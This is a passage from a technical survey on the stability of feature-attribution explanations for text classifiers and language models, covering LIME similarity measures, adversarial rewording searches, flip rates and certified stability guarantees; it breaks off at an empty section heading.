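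For RBO, the overlaps X_d/d from depth 1 to depth 7 are 0, 2/2, 2/3, 2/4, 2/5, 3/6 and 4/7. The lists end there, but the sum in the definition is infinite. Stopping at the last word gives 0.43 for p = 0.7 and 0.27 for p = 0.9. One can also extrapolate by assuming that the overlap stays at 4/7 at all greater depths. This adds p⁷ · 4/7 and gives 0.48 for p = 0.7 and 0.54 for p = 0.9.

Burger prints the formula that stops at the last word, but the values in the example, 0.48 and 0.54, must come from the extrapolated form, which Corsi and Urbano describe as the one people typically report. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), which compares the sources that AI search engines cite from one run to the next, uses the sum that stops at the last word and calls it a conservative lower bound.

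The difference is large for short explanations. With the shorter sum and p = 0.9, two identical lists of seven words have a similarity of only 0.52. If a study counted every similarity below 0.6 as a successful attack, it would count an unchanged seven-word explanation as a success.

Burger also reports a similarity of 0 for a measure the paper calls Kendall's tau. The usual Kendall distance counts pairs of words that appear in opposite orders in the two lists. The four shared words form six pairs, and only "rash" and "body" have switched order, which would give a similarity of 0.83. The paper's formula instead counts the positions where the two lists have different words, and in this example all seven positions differ.

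A similarity measure that counts the places where two rankings differ is extremely sensitive. If the last of seven words moves to the top and the others keep their order, every place holds a different word and the similarity is 0. The usual definition instead counts the pairs of words that have changed order, here 6 of 21, which gives a similarity of 0.71.

### How the measure decides the verdict

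To judge whether an attack on an explanation has succeeded, one has to choose a similarity measure and a threshold, because there is no natural end point like the label change in an attack on a classifier. Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, tested how much these choices matter. They explained DistilBERT's predictions with LIME and ran a search like XAIFooler on batches of 50 texts, guided by a different measure each time. The attack succeeded if it pushed the similarity below a threshold between 30% and 60%.

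Similarity measures can give very different scores to the same pair of explanations. In a description of heartburn, the search changed "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked". "Heartburn" stayed in first place, while "eat" fell from second to fourth. RBO with p = 0.5 put the similarity of the two explanations at 0.75, and the Jaccard index put it at 0.72. The count of matching places gave 0.10, and a Jaccard index that weights words by their LIME scores gave 0.90. With a threshold of 50%, the attack clearly succeeds by the count of matching places but clearly fails by the other three measures.

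The success rates vary just as widely. Burger's later paper repeats them and adds a correction for synonyms. These are the rates at the 50% threshold:

| Measure | Gender bias, standard | Gender bias, with synonyms | Symptoms, standard | Symptoms, with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching places ("Kendall") | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Jaccard index | 0.88 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| Spearman's footrule | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0 |
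| RBO, p = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| RBO, p = 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |

Even before the correction, the attack on the gender-bias texts succeeded between 7% and 100% of the time, depending on the similarity measure. Results from a single measure could therefore make LIME look either useless on text or quite stable.

Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, attribute the rates near 100% in the top row to LIME's own variation. This is probably half of the reason, and the similarity measure the other half. Another run of LIME can reorder a few words with scores close to zero, but this brings the similarity near zero only if the measure counts matching positions. The usual Kendall distance would change much less.

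The high rates for the Jaccard index have a different cause. If LIME lists the same positions in the text before and after a substitution, the index depends only on how many of the listed words the search replaced. In the rash example, the search replaced three of the seven listed words, so the index is 0.40, and it would still be 0.40 if LIME had given every position the same score as before. In such cases the index measures the change to the text rather than any change in the explanation.

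At p = 0.9, the search fails because the weight is spread far down the list, so it would have to disturb many positions at once. The low rates at this setting therefore do not show that the top of the explanation is hard to change. This reading differs from that of the 2024 comparison, which suggests that p = 0.9 requires the top words to fall substantially.

A stricter threshold also requires more changes to the text. The search needed one replacement to bring the similarity for one headache description below 60%, changing "pain relievers" to "agony relievers". It needed seven to get below 30%, and the patient in the resulting text reported "assuming headaches". Few readers would accept the second text as a harmless variant, so a success at 30% may be weaker evidence against LIME than a success at 60%.

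The comparison lacks a baseline for each measure. The 2024 paper warns that thresholds near 70% approach LIME's inherent variation for some datasets, but a single figure cannot apply to measures whose scores for the same pair of explanations differ by 0.80. Rerunning LIME on the unchanged texts and counting how often each measure indicated a success would show how much of each measure's success rate is due to the substitutions.

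The success rate also depends on the search method. Burger and Walter compared the usual greedy search with a genetic algorithm on about 20 texts per dataset. On the symptom data, with RBO at p = 0.5 and a threshold of 30%, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 45% of the texts and the greedy search on 9%. On the gender-bias data, with the version of the place count that weights words by their LIME scores, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 53% and the greedy search on 65%. The samples are too small to show which search is better, but a low success rate from a greedy search does not prove that an explanation is stable.

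### Giving credit for synonyms

"Alarmed" in the rash example counts as a completely new word under all of these measures, although it occupies the same place as "worried" and means nearly the same. Burger's correction pairs each replacement with the word it replaced and gives the pair a synonym score between 0 and 1. The score is the cosine similarity of the two words in GloVe, a set of word embeddings trained here on Twitter posts. For the Jaccard index, the synonym scores of the pairs are added to the number of shared words:

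J_W(A, B) = (shared words + sum of the synonym scores) / |A ∪ B|

Burger reports a weighted Jaccard index of 0.64 for the rash example, which implies an average synonym score of 0.8 for the three pairs. RBO receives the same kind of credit at each depth. The next table compares Burger's results with what the measures would give if each replacement counted as exactly the same word as the original:

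| Measure | Standard | Burger's weighted value | Replacements count as the same word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.40 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Matching places | 0 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Spearman's footrule | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| RBO, p = 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Two of the weighted RBO values are too high. The top-ranked words, "rash" and "body", are not replacements, so the overlap at depth 1 is zero with or without synonyms. RBO therefore cannot exceed p, but the printed values are 0.88 for p = 0.5 and 0.89 for p = 0.7. With a synonym score of 0.8 for each pair, they should be about 0.46 and 0.62. The example makes the correction look much more effective for RBO than it is. The success rates are more believable in this respect, since they barely change for p = 0.5.

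The correction eliminates nearly all successful attacks for the Jaccard index and the footrule. On the gender-bias texts, the success rate falls from 0.88 to 0 for the Jaccard index and from 0.83 to 0.02 for the footrule. Burger applied the correction only after the search had finished, so these results don't show that LIME was stable on these texts.

The search stops once the standard similarity is below the threshold, so most of the successful texts end up just below it. For the Jaccard index at the 50% threshold, their average similarity was 0.46. Even a small increase brings such a text back above 0.50, and correcting for synonyms raised the average to 0.61. An attacker who knew about the correction would have kept searching or chosen other words.

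Burger argues that applying the correction afterwards understates its effect. It seems more likely to overstate the effect on the success rates, because a search guided by the corrected measure could find damaging texts that the original search did not target. Burger did not run this search because it would have taken more than a month of computation.

The footrule formula has another weakness. It divides the number of places between a word and its replacement by their synonym score, so if both are in the same place, the distance is 0 whatever the score is. Replacing "worried" with "calm" would add nothing to the distance as long as "calm" was also in third place. This may be one reason the correction removes almost every success under the footrule.

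The samples are also small. On the gender-bias data, a rate of 0.83 is impossible with 50 texts, but every rate in the table fits a total of 42. With 42 texts, the fall from 0.28 to 0.14 for RBO at p = 0.7 would be from 12 texts to 6. All of these results come from one classifier, DistilBERT, and from short texts. Testing film reviews would have taken about 125 days of computation, although LIME varied most on them when the text was unchanged.

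### When a synonym is the same reason

The correction assumes that a synonym in an explanation gives a reader the same reason as the original word. How much this assumption matters depends on how synonyms are identified. When Burger replaced GloVe with WordNet, which treats two words as either synonyms or not, the average success rate for the Jaccard index rose from 0.01 to 0.34 on the gender-bias texts and from 0.08 to 0.28 on the symptom data. Burger's conclusion that the choice between GloVe and WordNet is not particularly important holds for RBO but not for the Jaccard index.

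Embeddings can place words with different meanings close together. In one of Burger and Walter's examples, the search changed a rash on the "knees" to a rash on the "hips", and the new text met all the constraints. A correction based on embeddings would probably give this pair a high synonym score, although a doctor would not consider the two words interchangeable.

A low synonym score is equally poor evidence about the explanation. If "hips" had exactly the same influence on the prediction as "knees", a lower synonym score would still reduce the similarity of the two explanations and make LIME look less stable, even though LIME's scores had not changed. The substitution would be at fault, and the sensible response is to exclude the altered text from the neighbourhood.

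It therefore seems better to use meaning only to decide which texts are close enough to compare. Once a substitution passes that test, one can pair the new word with the old one and compare their influence. In the rash example, "alarmed" has the same rank as "worried", so the explanation still gives the same reason. "Real" is also close in meaning to "really", but it has fallen from fourth place to seventh. A Jaccard index that gave synonyms full credit would count both pairs as perfect matches and would not reflect this drop in rank.

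Even when the words are paired correctly, a change in influence may come from the classifier rather than from LIME. The classifier may treat "sickly" differently from "sick", as with "agreeable" and "pleasing" in the film line, and a faithful explanation should then rank the two words differently.

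## Stability under typing errors, deletions and paraphrase in language models

XAIFooler and similar searches test explanations against the most damaging substitutions they can find. People who type support tickets or case notes make mistakes more or less at random, so a company that shows explanations to its staff may care more about how often ordinary errors and rewordings change those explanations. Researchers at Workday, which sells finance and personnel software, studied this in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* by altering texts at random and averaging the results.

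### The flip rate

The Workday researchers explained each prediction by occlusion, which needs n + 1 runs of the model for a text of n words and no access to its internals. Let top(x) be the place of the highest-scoring word in text x, counting from the left, with ties going to the leftmost word. For N texts and their altered versions x̃, the flip rate is

FR = (1/N) · Σ 1[top(x) ≠ top(x̃)]

The bracket is 1 if the two places differ and 0 if they are the same. The flip rate is an average criterion that uses this value as its explanation distance and has no input distance or prediction condition.

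In the film line "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort", occlusion gives "routine" the highest score, 0.60, and "routine" is in sixth place. Suppose the hypothetical classifier treats the misspelling "rotuine" and the synonym "ordinary" exactly like "routine". Five altered versions then give these results:

| Change | Top word | Place | Flip by place | Flip by spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
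| "intermittently" deleted | routine | 5 | yes | no |
| "mostly" and "routine" change places | routine | 5 | yes | no |
| "rotuine" for "routine" | rotuine | 6 | no | yes |
| "ordinary" for "routine" | ordinary | 6 | no | yes |
| "routine" deleted | pleasing | 3 | yes | yes |

Comparing the top words either by position or by spelling gives a flip rate of 0.60, but the two methods disagree on four of the five versions. Tracing each word back to the original text gives a flip rate of 0.20, because the top word changes only in the last version. That flip is unavoidable, since the original top word was deleted from that version.

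### Six models and 64,800 comparisons

The experiment used six kinds of change: swapping neighbouring characters, deleting characters, deleting words, shuffling nearby words, replacing words with WordNet synonyms, and translating the text into German and back. Each had three severity settings, which for the first five meant changing 5%, 10% or 20% of the characters or words. Testing six models on 200 texts from each of three datasets gave 64,800 comparisons. The generative models classified texts by following a prompt, and their scores came from the probabilities of the possible label words.

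| Model | Parameters | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB | Average flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 0.413 | 0.422 | 0.590 | 0.475 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 0.282 | 0.504 | 0.607 | 0.465 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.168 | 0.147 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.149 | 0.111 | 0.189 | 0.150 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.146 | 0.051 | 0.159 | 0.119 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 0.102 | 0.031 | 0.115 | 0.083 |

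The average was 0.470 for the two encoders and 0.125 for the four generative models. The gap was nearly the same among texts whose label did not change. Excluding the other texts could not have made much difference, because every model kept its label on at least 96% of the altered texts on average.

For the encoders, the flip rate was 0.834 after word deletion and 0.692 after shuffling, but only about 0.03 after synonym replacement or back-translation. For the generative models, it was 0.198 after deletion, 0.221 after shuffling and about 0.02 after synonym replacement or back-translation. Judging from the overall averages, the rate after typing errors was about 0.62 for the encoders and 0.14 for the generative models. These errors were much denser than in ordinary writing, with about 60 in a 230-word review at the mildest setting and about one per word at the most severe.

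### Places or words?

The printed formula compares the top-ranked word's positions in the text, which deletion and shuffling change even when the same word stays top-ranked. In a 230-word review, the 5% setting deletes 11 words. If the top-ranked word is equally likely to be anywhere in the review, at least one deletion falls on it or before it about 92% of the time. Comparing positions would therefore give a flip rate of about 0.92 for such reviews even if deleting other words never changed which word ranked highest.

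The encoders' results fit this reading, because their flip rate is very high after deletion and very low after synonym replacement, which doesn't shift word positions. The generative models' rate of 0.198 after deletion fits only if their top word is usually near the start of the text. Ties could put it there, because if a model's probability stays at 1.00 whichever word is missing, every word scores zero and the first word counts as the top word. The same happens after the change, so the explanation counts as stable although it contains no information. Counting the texts in which all words tie would show whether this matters.

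If the researchers compared words instead, the deletion results need a different correction. Deletion removes the top word in 5%, 10% or 20% of cases, depending on the setting, so about 0.12 of the generative models' 0.198 would be unavoidable. For the encoders, this reading would mean that deleting a few random words usually changed the top word, while replacing the same number with synonyms almost never did.

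The low rate for back-translation is hard to explain on either reading, since translating a long review into German and back should add or remove some words and rephrase others. The changes may have been small because the intermediate language was German. *perturber* (2026), a tool for rewording test inputs, lets users choose the intermediate language because more distant languages change a text more. Alternatively, many texts may have come back unchanged, which would count as perfect stability. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem in its robustness test by never substituting the original question for a failed rewrite.

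### Size, architecture and training

The Workday researchers acknowledge that their comparison does not separate the effect of architecture from that of size. Their smallest generative model has 56 times as many parameters as RoBERTa, and they say that separating the two effects would require smaller generative models or larger encoders. Elsewhere they attribute the advantage to architecture because Qwen 7B and Llama 8B have almost the same flip rate. But both models are generative and about the same size, so their similarity cannot show whether architecture or size is responsible.

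RoBERTa had a label consistency of 1.000 on all three datasets, although some altered texts had lost a fifth of their words. The researchers describe this as a paradox of robust labels and unstable reasons. A simpler explanation is that the classifier may have given every text the same label. The standard base versions of BERT and RoBERTa have no trained classification layer, and the paper reports neither the encoders' accuracy nor any training for these tasks. With an untrained layer, all the probabilities would be nearly the same, and tiny differences would determine the top word. This is only a suspicion, but reporting the encoders' accuracy would settle it.

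The paper recommends the 70-billion-parameter model for audits and regulated uses, though it costs 636 times as much as BERT. It warns that a stable explanation can be consistently misleading, and that the results cover only text classification. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) recommends encoders instead for such uses, arguing that they are easier to audit with methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients, and that the outputs of generative models are sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

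The occlusion method may also affect the comparison. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that results can depend on whether one deletes a token or replaces it. The flip rates above apply only to deletion.

### Why random synonyms rarely change the top word

Random synonyms changed the top word in about 3% of cases, whereas the searches by Yin and colleagues changed whole rankings. The results differ partly because the flip rate counts only changes to the top word. In the film line, "routine" scores 0.60 and no other word scores above zero, so a synonym for "mostly" would have to change the scores a great deal to put another word first. Reordering the five words that score zero lowers the Spearman correlation but does not affect the flip rate. In the tests by Sinha and colleagues, even random substitutions lowered this correlation noticeably.

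The other reason is that a search tries many variants. Suppose a random substitution has a 0.03 probability of changing the top word. If a search tries 45 variants and their results are independent, the probability that at least one changes the top word is 1 − 0.97⁴⁵, or about 75%. The results are not independent, because a text with one dominant word will keep that word on top in nearly all variants, so the share of texts where the search succeeds would be lower. A greedy search can also combine several replacements that each have a small effect. An explanation can therefore be stable under ordinary rewording and still be easy to attack.

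*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) measures how stable medical language models' answers are when a case is reworded, both on average and in the worst case. One measure is the share of rewordings that change the answer. Another is whether the answer stays correct, or stays incorrect, under every rewording.

### SHAP explanations of reworded texts

In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure stability as the average cosine similarity between SHAP explanations of different texts with the same label. They then replace words with WordNet synonyms at a probability of 20%, which they call paraphrasing, and compute the average again. For BERT on the SST-2 test set, the average fell from 0.110 to 0.095, a 14% drop.

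This score mainly measures how similar the explanations of different reviews are, and it never compares a text with its own paraphrase. We have little reason to expect the third word of one review to matter as much as the third word of another. For example, two positive reviews might have the explanations (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6), which have a cosine similarity of 0. If the synonyms swapped these explanations, the similarity would still be 0, although both explanations had changed completely. Sakib and colleagues also conclude that DistilBERT's explanations were more robust to paraphrasing than BERT's, but DistilBERT's score on the same test set fell by 23%, from 0.0061 to 0.0047.

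Using three detectors of machine-written text, Schoenegger and colleagues compared each of 305 documents with five altered versions that kept the detector's label. They measured agreement between the explanations with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Besides SHAP and LIME, they tested Anchor, which looks for a set of words whose presence is enough to make the same prediction likely.

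| Method | Agreement between reruns on the same text | Agreement after altering the text |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.695 | 0.596 |
| LIME | 0.136 | 0.394 |
| Anchor | 0.160 | 0.210 |
| Random scores | −0.167 | −0.139 |

LIME and Anchor explanations agreed more when the text changed than when it stayed the same. Changing the text should not reduce sampling noise, so the two tests probably differ in some other way, such as the random seeds or the parts of the text they compare. Subtracting one column from the other would therefore not isolate the effect of changing the text.

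SHAP's figures include variation from one of the detectors, DetectGPT, which can give the same document different scores in different runs. The version of SHAP in this experiment is deterministic and scored 1 in the rerun test for the other two detectors, so its average of 0.695 implies a score of only about 0.09 for DetectGPT.

SHAP's higher stability did not clearly help users. Schoenegger and colleagues asked 36 people to predict the detectors' decisions before and after seeing explanations. With SHAP, their accuracy rose from 0.755 to 0.778, which was not statistically significant. With LIME, it fell from 0.741 to 0.644, although participants rated LIME's explanations the most useful.

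Comparing explanations with a known answer can show whether rewording makes them worse or merely different. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) tests a method that identifies which messages in a conversation led a language model to an unsafe reply, and checks its results against annotated evidence. Paraphrasing every user message lowered the method's F1 score for finding the right messages from 61.9 to 46.9 out of 100, but lowered its score for finding the relevant passages only from 91.4 to 88.0, so the size of the effect depended on the level of detail.

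### Explanations written in words

Generative models can also explain their answers in sentences, and two sentences can give the same reason without sharing many words. In *RobustExplain*, Zhang, Friedman and colleagues (2026) asked four models to explain product recommendations before and after altering the customers' histories, for example by adding random items. They compared each pair of explanations by word counts, the Jaccard overlap of keywords, shared word sequences and length, and combined the four results into one score.

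The average score was about 0.51, and it fell by only 1.7% from the mildest to the most severe changes. Most of the difference between the explanations may therefore not come from the altered histories. Different wording lowers the score even when the reason is the same, so two explanations of one unchanged history might also score well below 1. Generating and scoring such pairs would provide the missing baseline.

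Sentence embeddings are more tolerant of different wording, but they can give high scores to any two texts on the same topic. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), responses to questions about bird flu had an average similarity above 0.95 for each of five reasoning prompts. The scale ran from 0 to 1, and if the rescaling was (1 + cos)/2, a score of 0.95 corresponds to a cosine of 0.90. Without a score for responses that give different reasons, it is hard to tell how much agreement these scores represent.

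A language model may reverse its answer with little change in its reasoning text. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning texts a model produced when it gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions. These pairs of texts were 96% as similar as pairs with the same answer. In one case, both texts listed the same three facts about a Japanese astronomer before reaching different conclusions. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning differed significantly more when its answer changed.

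*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore splits each reasoning text into separate claims and uses a language model to estimate whether each claim implies the other. The distance between claims c and c′ is

d(c, c′) = 1 − ½ · [p(c ⇒ c′) + p(c′ ⇒ c)]

For example, "the film is dull and routine" implies "the film is dull", but not the reverse. If the probabilities of these two implications are 0.95 and 0.25, the distance is 0.40. Contradictory claims should have a distance near 1, even if they differ by only one word. The score compares only texts that support the model's most common answer, so it does not penalise an explanation for changing along with the answer.

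This condition matters because rewording a question often changes the answer. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six models on 150 medical exam questions, with three paraphrases of each. Depending on the model, the answer stayed the same for 49% to 90% of the paraphrases.

Bolla and colleagues also asked each unchanged question ten times. The reasoning texts had an average embedding similarity of 0.66 to 0.89, depending on the model, but the models' lists of key factors had an average Jaccard index of only 0.03 to 0.13. If two lists of five factors share one factor, the index is 1/9, or 0.11. The real overlap may be higher, because exact matching would count "cardiac anomalies" and "heart defects" as different factors. *Assessing the Stability of LLM-Generated Explanations in Network Security via Repeated Sampling* (2026) likewise reports that a model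 can justify its decision about identical network traffic in substantially different ways from run to run.

This variation makes the effect of a paraphrase hard to measure. In an example from Bolla and colleagues about a newborn with a heart defect, GPT-4o-mini's key factors before and after paraphrasing had a Jaccard index of 0.042. But the same model's lists averaged 0.13 even when the question did not change, so rerun variation could account for much of the difference. The paraphrase that changed the diagnosis also seems to have replaced an unusually small jaw and a cleft palate with "distinct facial features", which may have removed information the model needed.

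Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, tried to measure how much an altered question should affect the answer. A human annotator rated 96 altered questions from 0, for changes that do not interfere with the reasoning, to 3, for changes that clearly support a different answer. These ratings had a correlation of −0.10 with embedding distance and 0.07 with the change in how predictable the text was. Their correlation with ratings from a language model given the original question, its reasoning and the rating criteria was 0.89.

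The comparison favours the language model, because the embeddings lacked the context that the ratings depended on. But whether a change matters often depends on context. Turning "bacon is meat" into "bacon is a vegetable" changes the meaning greatly but may be irrelevant to a particular question. Even when the language model rated a change as 0, the four small models in the study often changed their answers more than 20% of the time.

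Training can make written explanations more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate. *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (2024) trained a model on related questions whose answers followed from the same explanation, and improved consistency by a relative 10% on four datasets. In the paper's example, the explanation that sparrows can fly because all birds can fly implies that penguins can fly too, so a model that gives this answer is consistent even though both the explanation and the answer are false.

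## Guarantees that a prediction survives when features are added to the explanation

Rewording a text can change both its meaning and the classifier's behaviour, and no available distance reliably measures the size of the change. Keeping the text fixed and varying how much of it the classifier receives avoids this problem. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) treats an explanation as a set of features to keep, such as the quarter of the words or image patches with the highest LIME scores. It calls the explanation stable if the classifier's prediction from the kept features stays the same when more features are added.

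Unlike the stability in the earlier criteria, this property involves only one explanation, so there is no explanation distance to measure. The test is instead whether the prediction condition holds. Conti and colleagues therefore describe it separately from work on how attribution scores vary across altered inputs.

### Counting revealed features

A mask α has a 1 for each kept feature and a 0 for each hidden one, and x ⊙ α is the input with the hidden features blanked out. The explanation α is stable with radius r if

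class of F(x ⊙ α′) = class of F(x ⊙ α), for every α′ that reveals at most r more features

The definition works equally well for words and image patches. The distance between two masks is the number of entries in which they differ, so the smallest step is always one feature. Nobody has to find synonyms or match lists of different words, because all the masks refer to the same text.

A hypothetical classifier labels the film line "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort" as positive or negative. With only "routine" visible, it gives a 0.90 probability of a negative label. Revealing "pleasing" lowers this to 0.80, and revealing the other words has no effect. The prediction stays negative whichever of the six hidden words are revealed, so the explanation "routine" is stable with radius 6. With only "pleasing" visible, the probability of a negative label is 0.20, so the prediction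 is positive. Revealing "routine" makes it negative, so the explanation "pleasing" has radius 0.

An explanation that keeps every word is trivially stable, so the criterion is only useful for short explanations. Short explanations leave many masks to check. The film line with one kept word has 64 masks, but an image with 16 of its 64 patches kept has 2⁴⁸, or about 281 trillion.

### Averaging over random masks

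A guarantee for all masks within a radius requires a limit on how much each revealed feature can change the output. As with tables of yes/no columns, L = 1 always holds for class probabilities but is too large to be useful. Xue and colleagues get a smaller constant by changing the classifier. Their multiplicative smoothing replaces F with an average over random masks s, which keep each feature with probability λ:

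G(x, α) = E[F(x ⊙ α ⊙ s)]

The classifier now sees a feature only if both α and s keep it. Each class probability then satisfies

|G(x, α) − G(x, α′)| ≤ λ · (number of entries in which α and α′ differ)

The proof has four steps:

1. Apply the same random mask s to both α and α′.
2. The two masked inputs can differ only if s keeps at least one of the features in which α and α′ differ.
3. If there are r such features, the probability of this is at most λr, because each one survives with probability λ.
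4. Identical inputs give identical outputs, and different inputs give probabilities at most 1 apart, so the average difference is at most λr.

Revealing r features can lower the leading class by λr and raise the runner-up by λr. The prediction is therefore safe as long as 2λr is smaller than the gap between them, which gives the certified radius

r = (G_A − G_B) / (2λ)

where G_A and G_B are the two highest class probabilities at α. Suppose an explanation keeps eight words of a 20-word review, and the smoothed classifier gives these probabilities:

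| λ | Class probabilities | Gap | Gap/(2λ) | Certified additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 1 word |
| 1/8 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.60 | 2.4 | 2 words |

Stronger smoothing makes the classifier less certain but can still increase the radius. The gap cannot exceed 1, so the radius cannot exceed 1/(2λ), which is two features at λ = 1/4 and four at λ = 1/8. At λ = 1/2, guaranteeing the prediction when even one feature is added would require the classifier to be completely certain.

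Short explanations have a tighter limit. With "routine" as the explanation and λ = 1/4, the smoothed probability of a negative label is 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.60. The gap is 0.20 and the radius is 0.4, so the certificate covers no additions, although none would change the label. In general, if the classifier gives the labels equal probability on a blank text, the gap for an explanation of k words is at most kλ, because the chance that s keeps any of them is at most kλ. The certified radius is then at most k/2, so a one-word explanation can never be certified against any addition.

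Averaging over all independent masks would take 2ⁿ runs of the classifier for n features. But the proof depends only on each feature's own probability of staying visible, so the features need not be masked independently. Xue and colleagues therefore use a fixed set of 64 masks, with each feature visible in exactly a fraction λ of them (8 masks when λ = 1/8, for example). The average over this set is exact, so the certificate has no sampling error. Adding Gaussian noise to the mask, in the style of SmoothGrad, would not work because it would make the mask's zeros nonzero and expose traces of hidden features to the classifier.

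Xue and colleagues also certify how many unselected features one can remove from the full input. The formula is the same but uses the gap for the full input, so the result does not depend on the explanation. It is informative about the explanation only if the selected features alone give the same label as the full input. The printed theorem omits this condition, although the experiments check it. If the radii for adding and removing features are both at least half the number of unselected features, together they cover every mask between the explanation and the full input.

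### Certified radii for images and tweets

Xue and colleagues tested a vision transformer and ResNet50 on ImageNet, dividing each image into 64 patches. They built explanations from the patches ranked highest by LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and plain gradients. At λ = 1/8, the certificate can cover at most four added patches, or 6% of the image. A search on 250 images for additions that change the prediction suggested that the true radii were often much larger, up to half of the image. Xue and colleagues reasonably conclude that their certificates are conservative, although a failed search does not prove stability.

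For text, Xue and colleagues used RoBERTa on the sentiment part of TweetEval, a collection of labelled tweets. They trained all the models on masked inputs beforehand. Smoothing reduced accuracy more for ResNet50 than for the vision transformer or RoBERTa. SHAP tended to need the fewest features for an explanation with a radius of at least 1, and plain gradients the most, but Xue and colleagues do not consider these differences decisive.

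At such small radii, one could often check every addition directly. With 16 of 64 patches kept, there are 1,177 ways to reveal at most two more. A 28-token tweet with seven tokens kept has 7,547 ways to reveal at most four more. Running the original classifier on all of them would give an exact answer without smoothing. Smoothing needs only 64 runs, but its answer applies to the smoothed classifier, which is less accurate than the original.

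### How often the prediction survives

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, replace the worst case with an average. Their stability rate is

τ_r = P(class of F(x ⊙ α′) = class of F(x ⊙ α))

where α′ is a uniform random draw from all masks that reveal at most r more features, including the original mask. It needs no smoothing. The two explanations of the film line have these rates:

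| Explanation | Prediction | τ₁ | τ₂ | τ₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "routine" | negative | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "pleasing" | positive | 6/7 = 0.86 | 16/22 = 0.73 | 32/64 = 0.50 |

The stability rate of 0.86 for "pleasing" looks fairly high, although this explanation leads to the wrong label. The rate compares each prediction with the one from the explanation, not with the one from the full text, so one should first check that the explanation and the full text give the same prediction.

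To estimate the rate, one draws N masks, runs the classifier on each, and takes the share τ̂ of predictions that match. Each draw is a match or a mismatch, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

P(|τ̂ − τ_r| > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2Nε²)

Setting the right side to at most δ and solving for N gives

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.1 at 90% confidence, both ε and δ are 0.1, so N must be at least ln(20)/0.02 = 149.8. This matches the 150 samples that Jin and colleagues use. At the same confidence, an error of 0.05 would require 600 samples, and an error of 0.01 would require 14,979. The required number of samples does not depend on the classifier or the length of the input.

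An early draft of *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* illustrates this with a picture of a cardoon. When up to four patches were revealed, the classifier kept its prediction in 96.7% of the samples (145 of 150). With 90% confidence, the true rate is therefore at least 86.7%.

Sampling cannot rule out rare failures, although the researchers' blog, DebugML, says that the algorithm can also certify stability against every addition, with statistical guarantees. If the prediction stays the same in all 150 samples, one can conclude with 90% confidence only that at least 98.5% of possible additions preserve it. In the later experiments, each picture has 196 patches and the explanation keeps 49, so there are about 19 million ways to reveal at most four more. If 1.5% of these changed the prediction, that would be almost 300,000 failures.

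The meaning of the radius also changes as it grows. Most sets of at most five patches contain exactly five, so τ₅ mainly describes adding five patches. But most sets of at most 100 patches out of 147 contain about 74, because there are far more sets of that size than of size 100. So under the uniform definition, τ₁₀₀ mainly describes revealing half the hidden patches, and larger radii hardly change it. Computing a separate rate for each exact number of additions and taking the lowest, an alternative the draft mentions, avoids this.

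### Rates for images and text

Jin and colleagues tested explanations for a vision transformer and two ResNets on 2,000 ImageNet pictures. They kept the top 25% of patches as ranked by LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients or MFABA (another gradient-based method), and compared these explanations with random selections. They report that LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than the gradient methods, and that all four beat random selection. For one picture on the blog, the LIME and SHAP explanations looked similar, but their stability rates at radius 2 were 0.37 and 0.76.

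The draft reports that, for the vision transformer, the stability rate gives useful results at radii up to two orders of magnitude larger than the smoothing certificates do. However, the two guarantees differ, because the stability rate allows some added features to change the prediction, while the smoothing certificates allow none.

The rate also treats a near-tie as a complete failure. In another example with the cardoon, adding patches to a SHAP explanation changed the label to "artichoke", but the two probabilities were 50.19% and 49.74%. A limit on the change in the score, like the one Yin and colleagues use for word substitutions, would distinguish this case from a confident reversal.

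The text experiments used RoBERTa on 10,653 texts from six TweetEval tasks, with each token as a feature. The attribution methods were much harder to tell apart from one another, and even from random selection. One possible reason is that RoBERTa gives sparse text a default label and keeps it as more words appear, which would make almost any selection look stable. Counting how many explanations reproduce the label of the full text would help test this.

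### What mild smoothing adds

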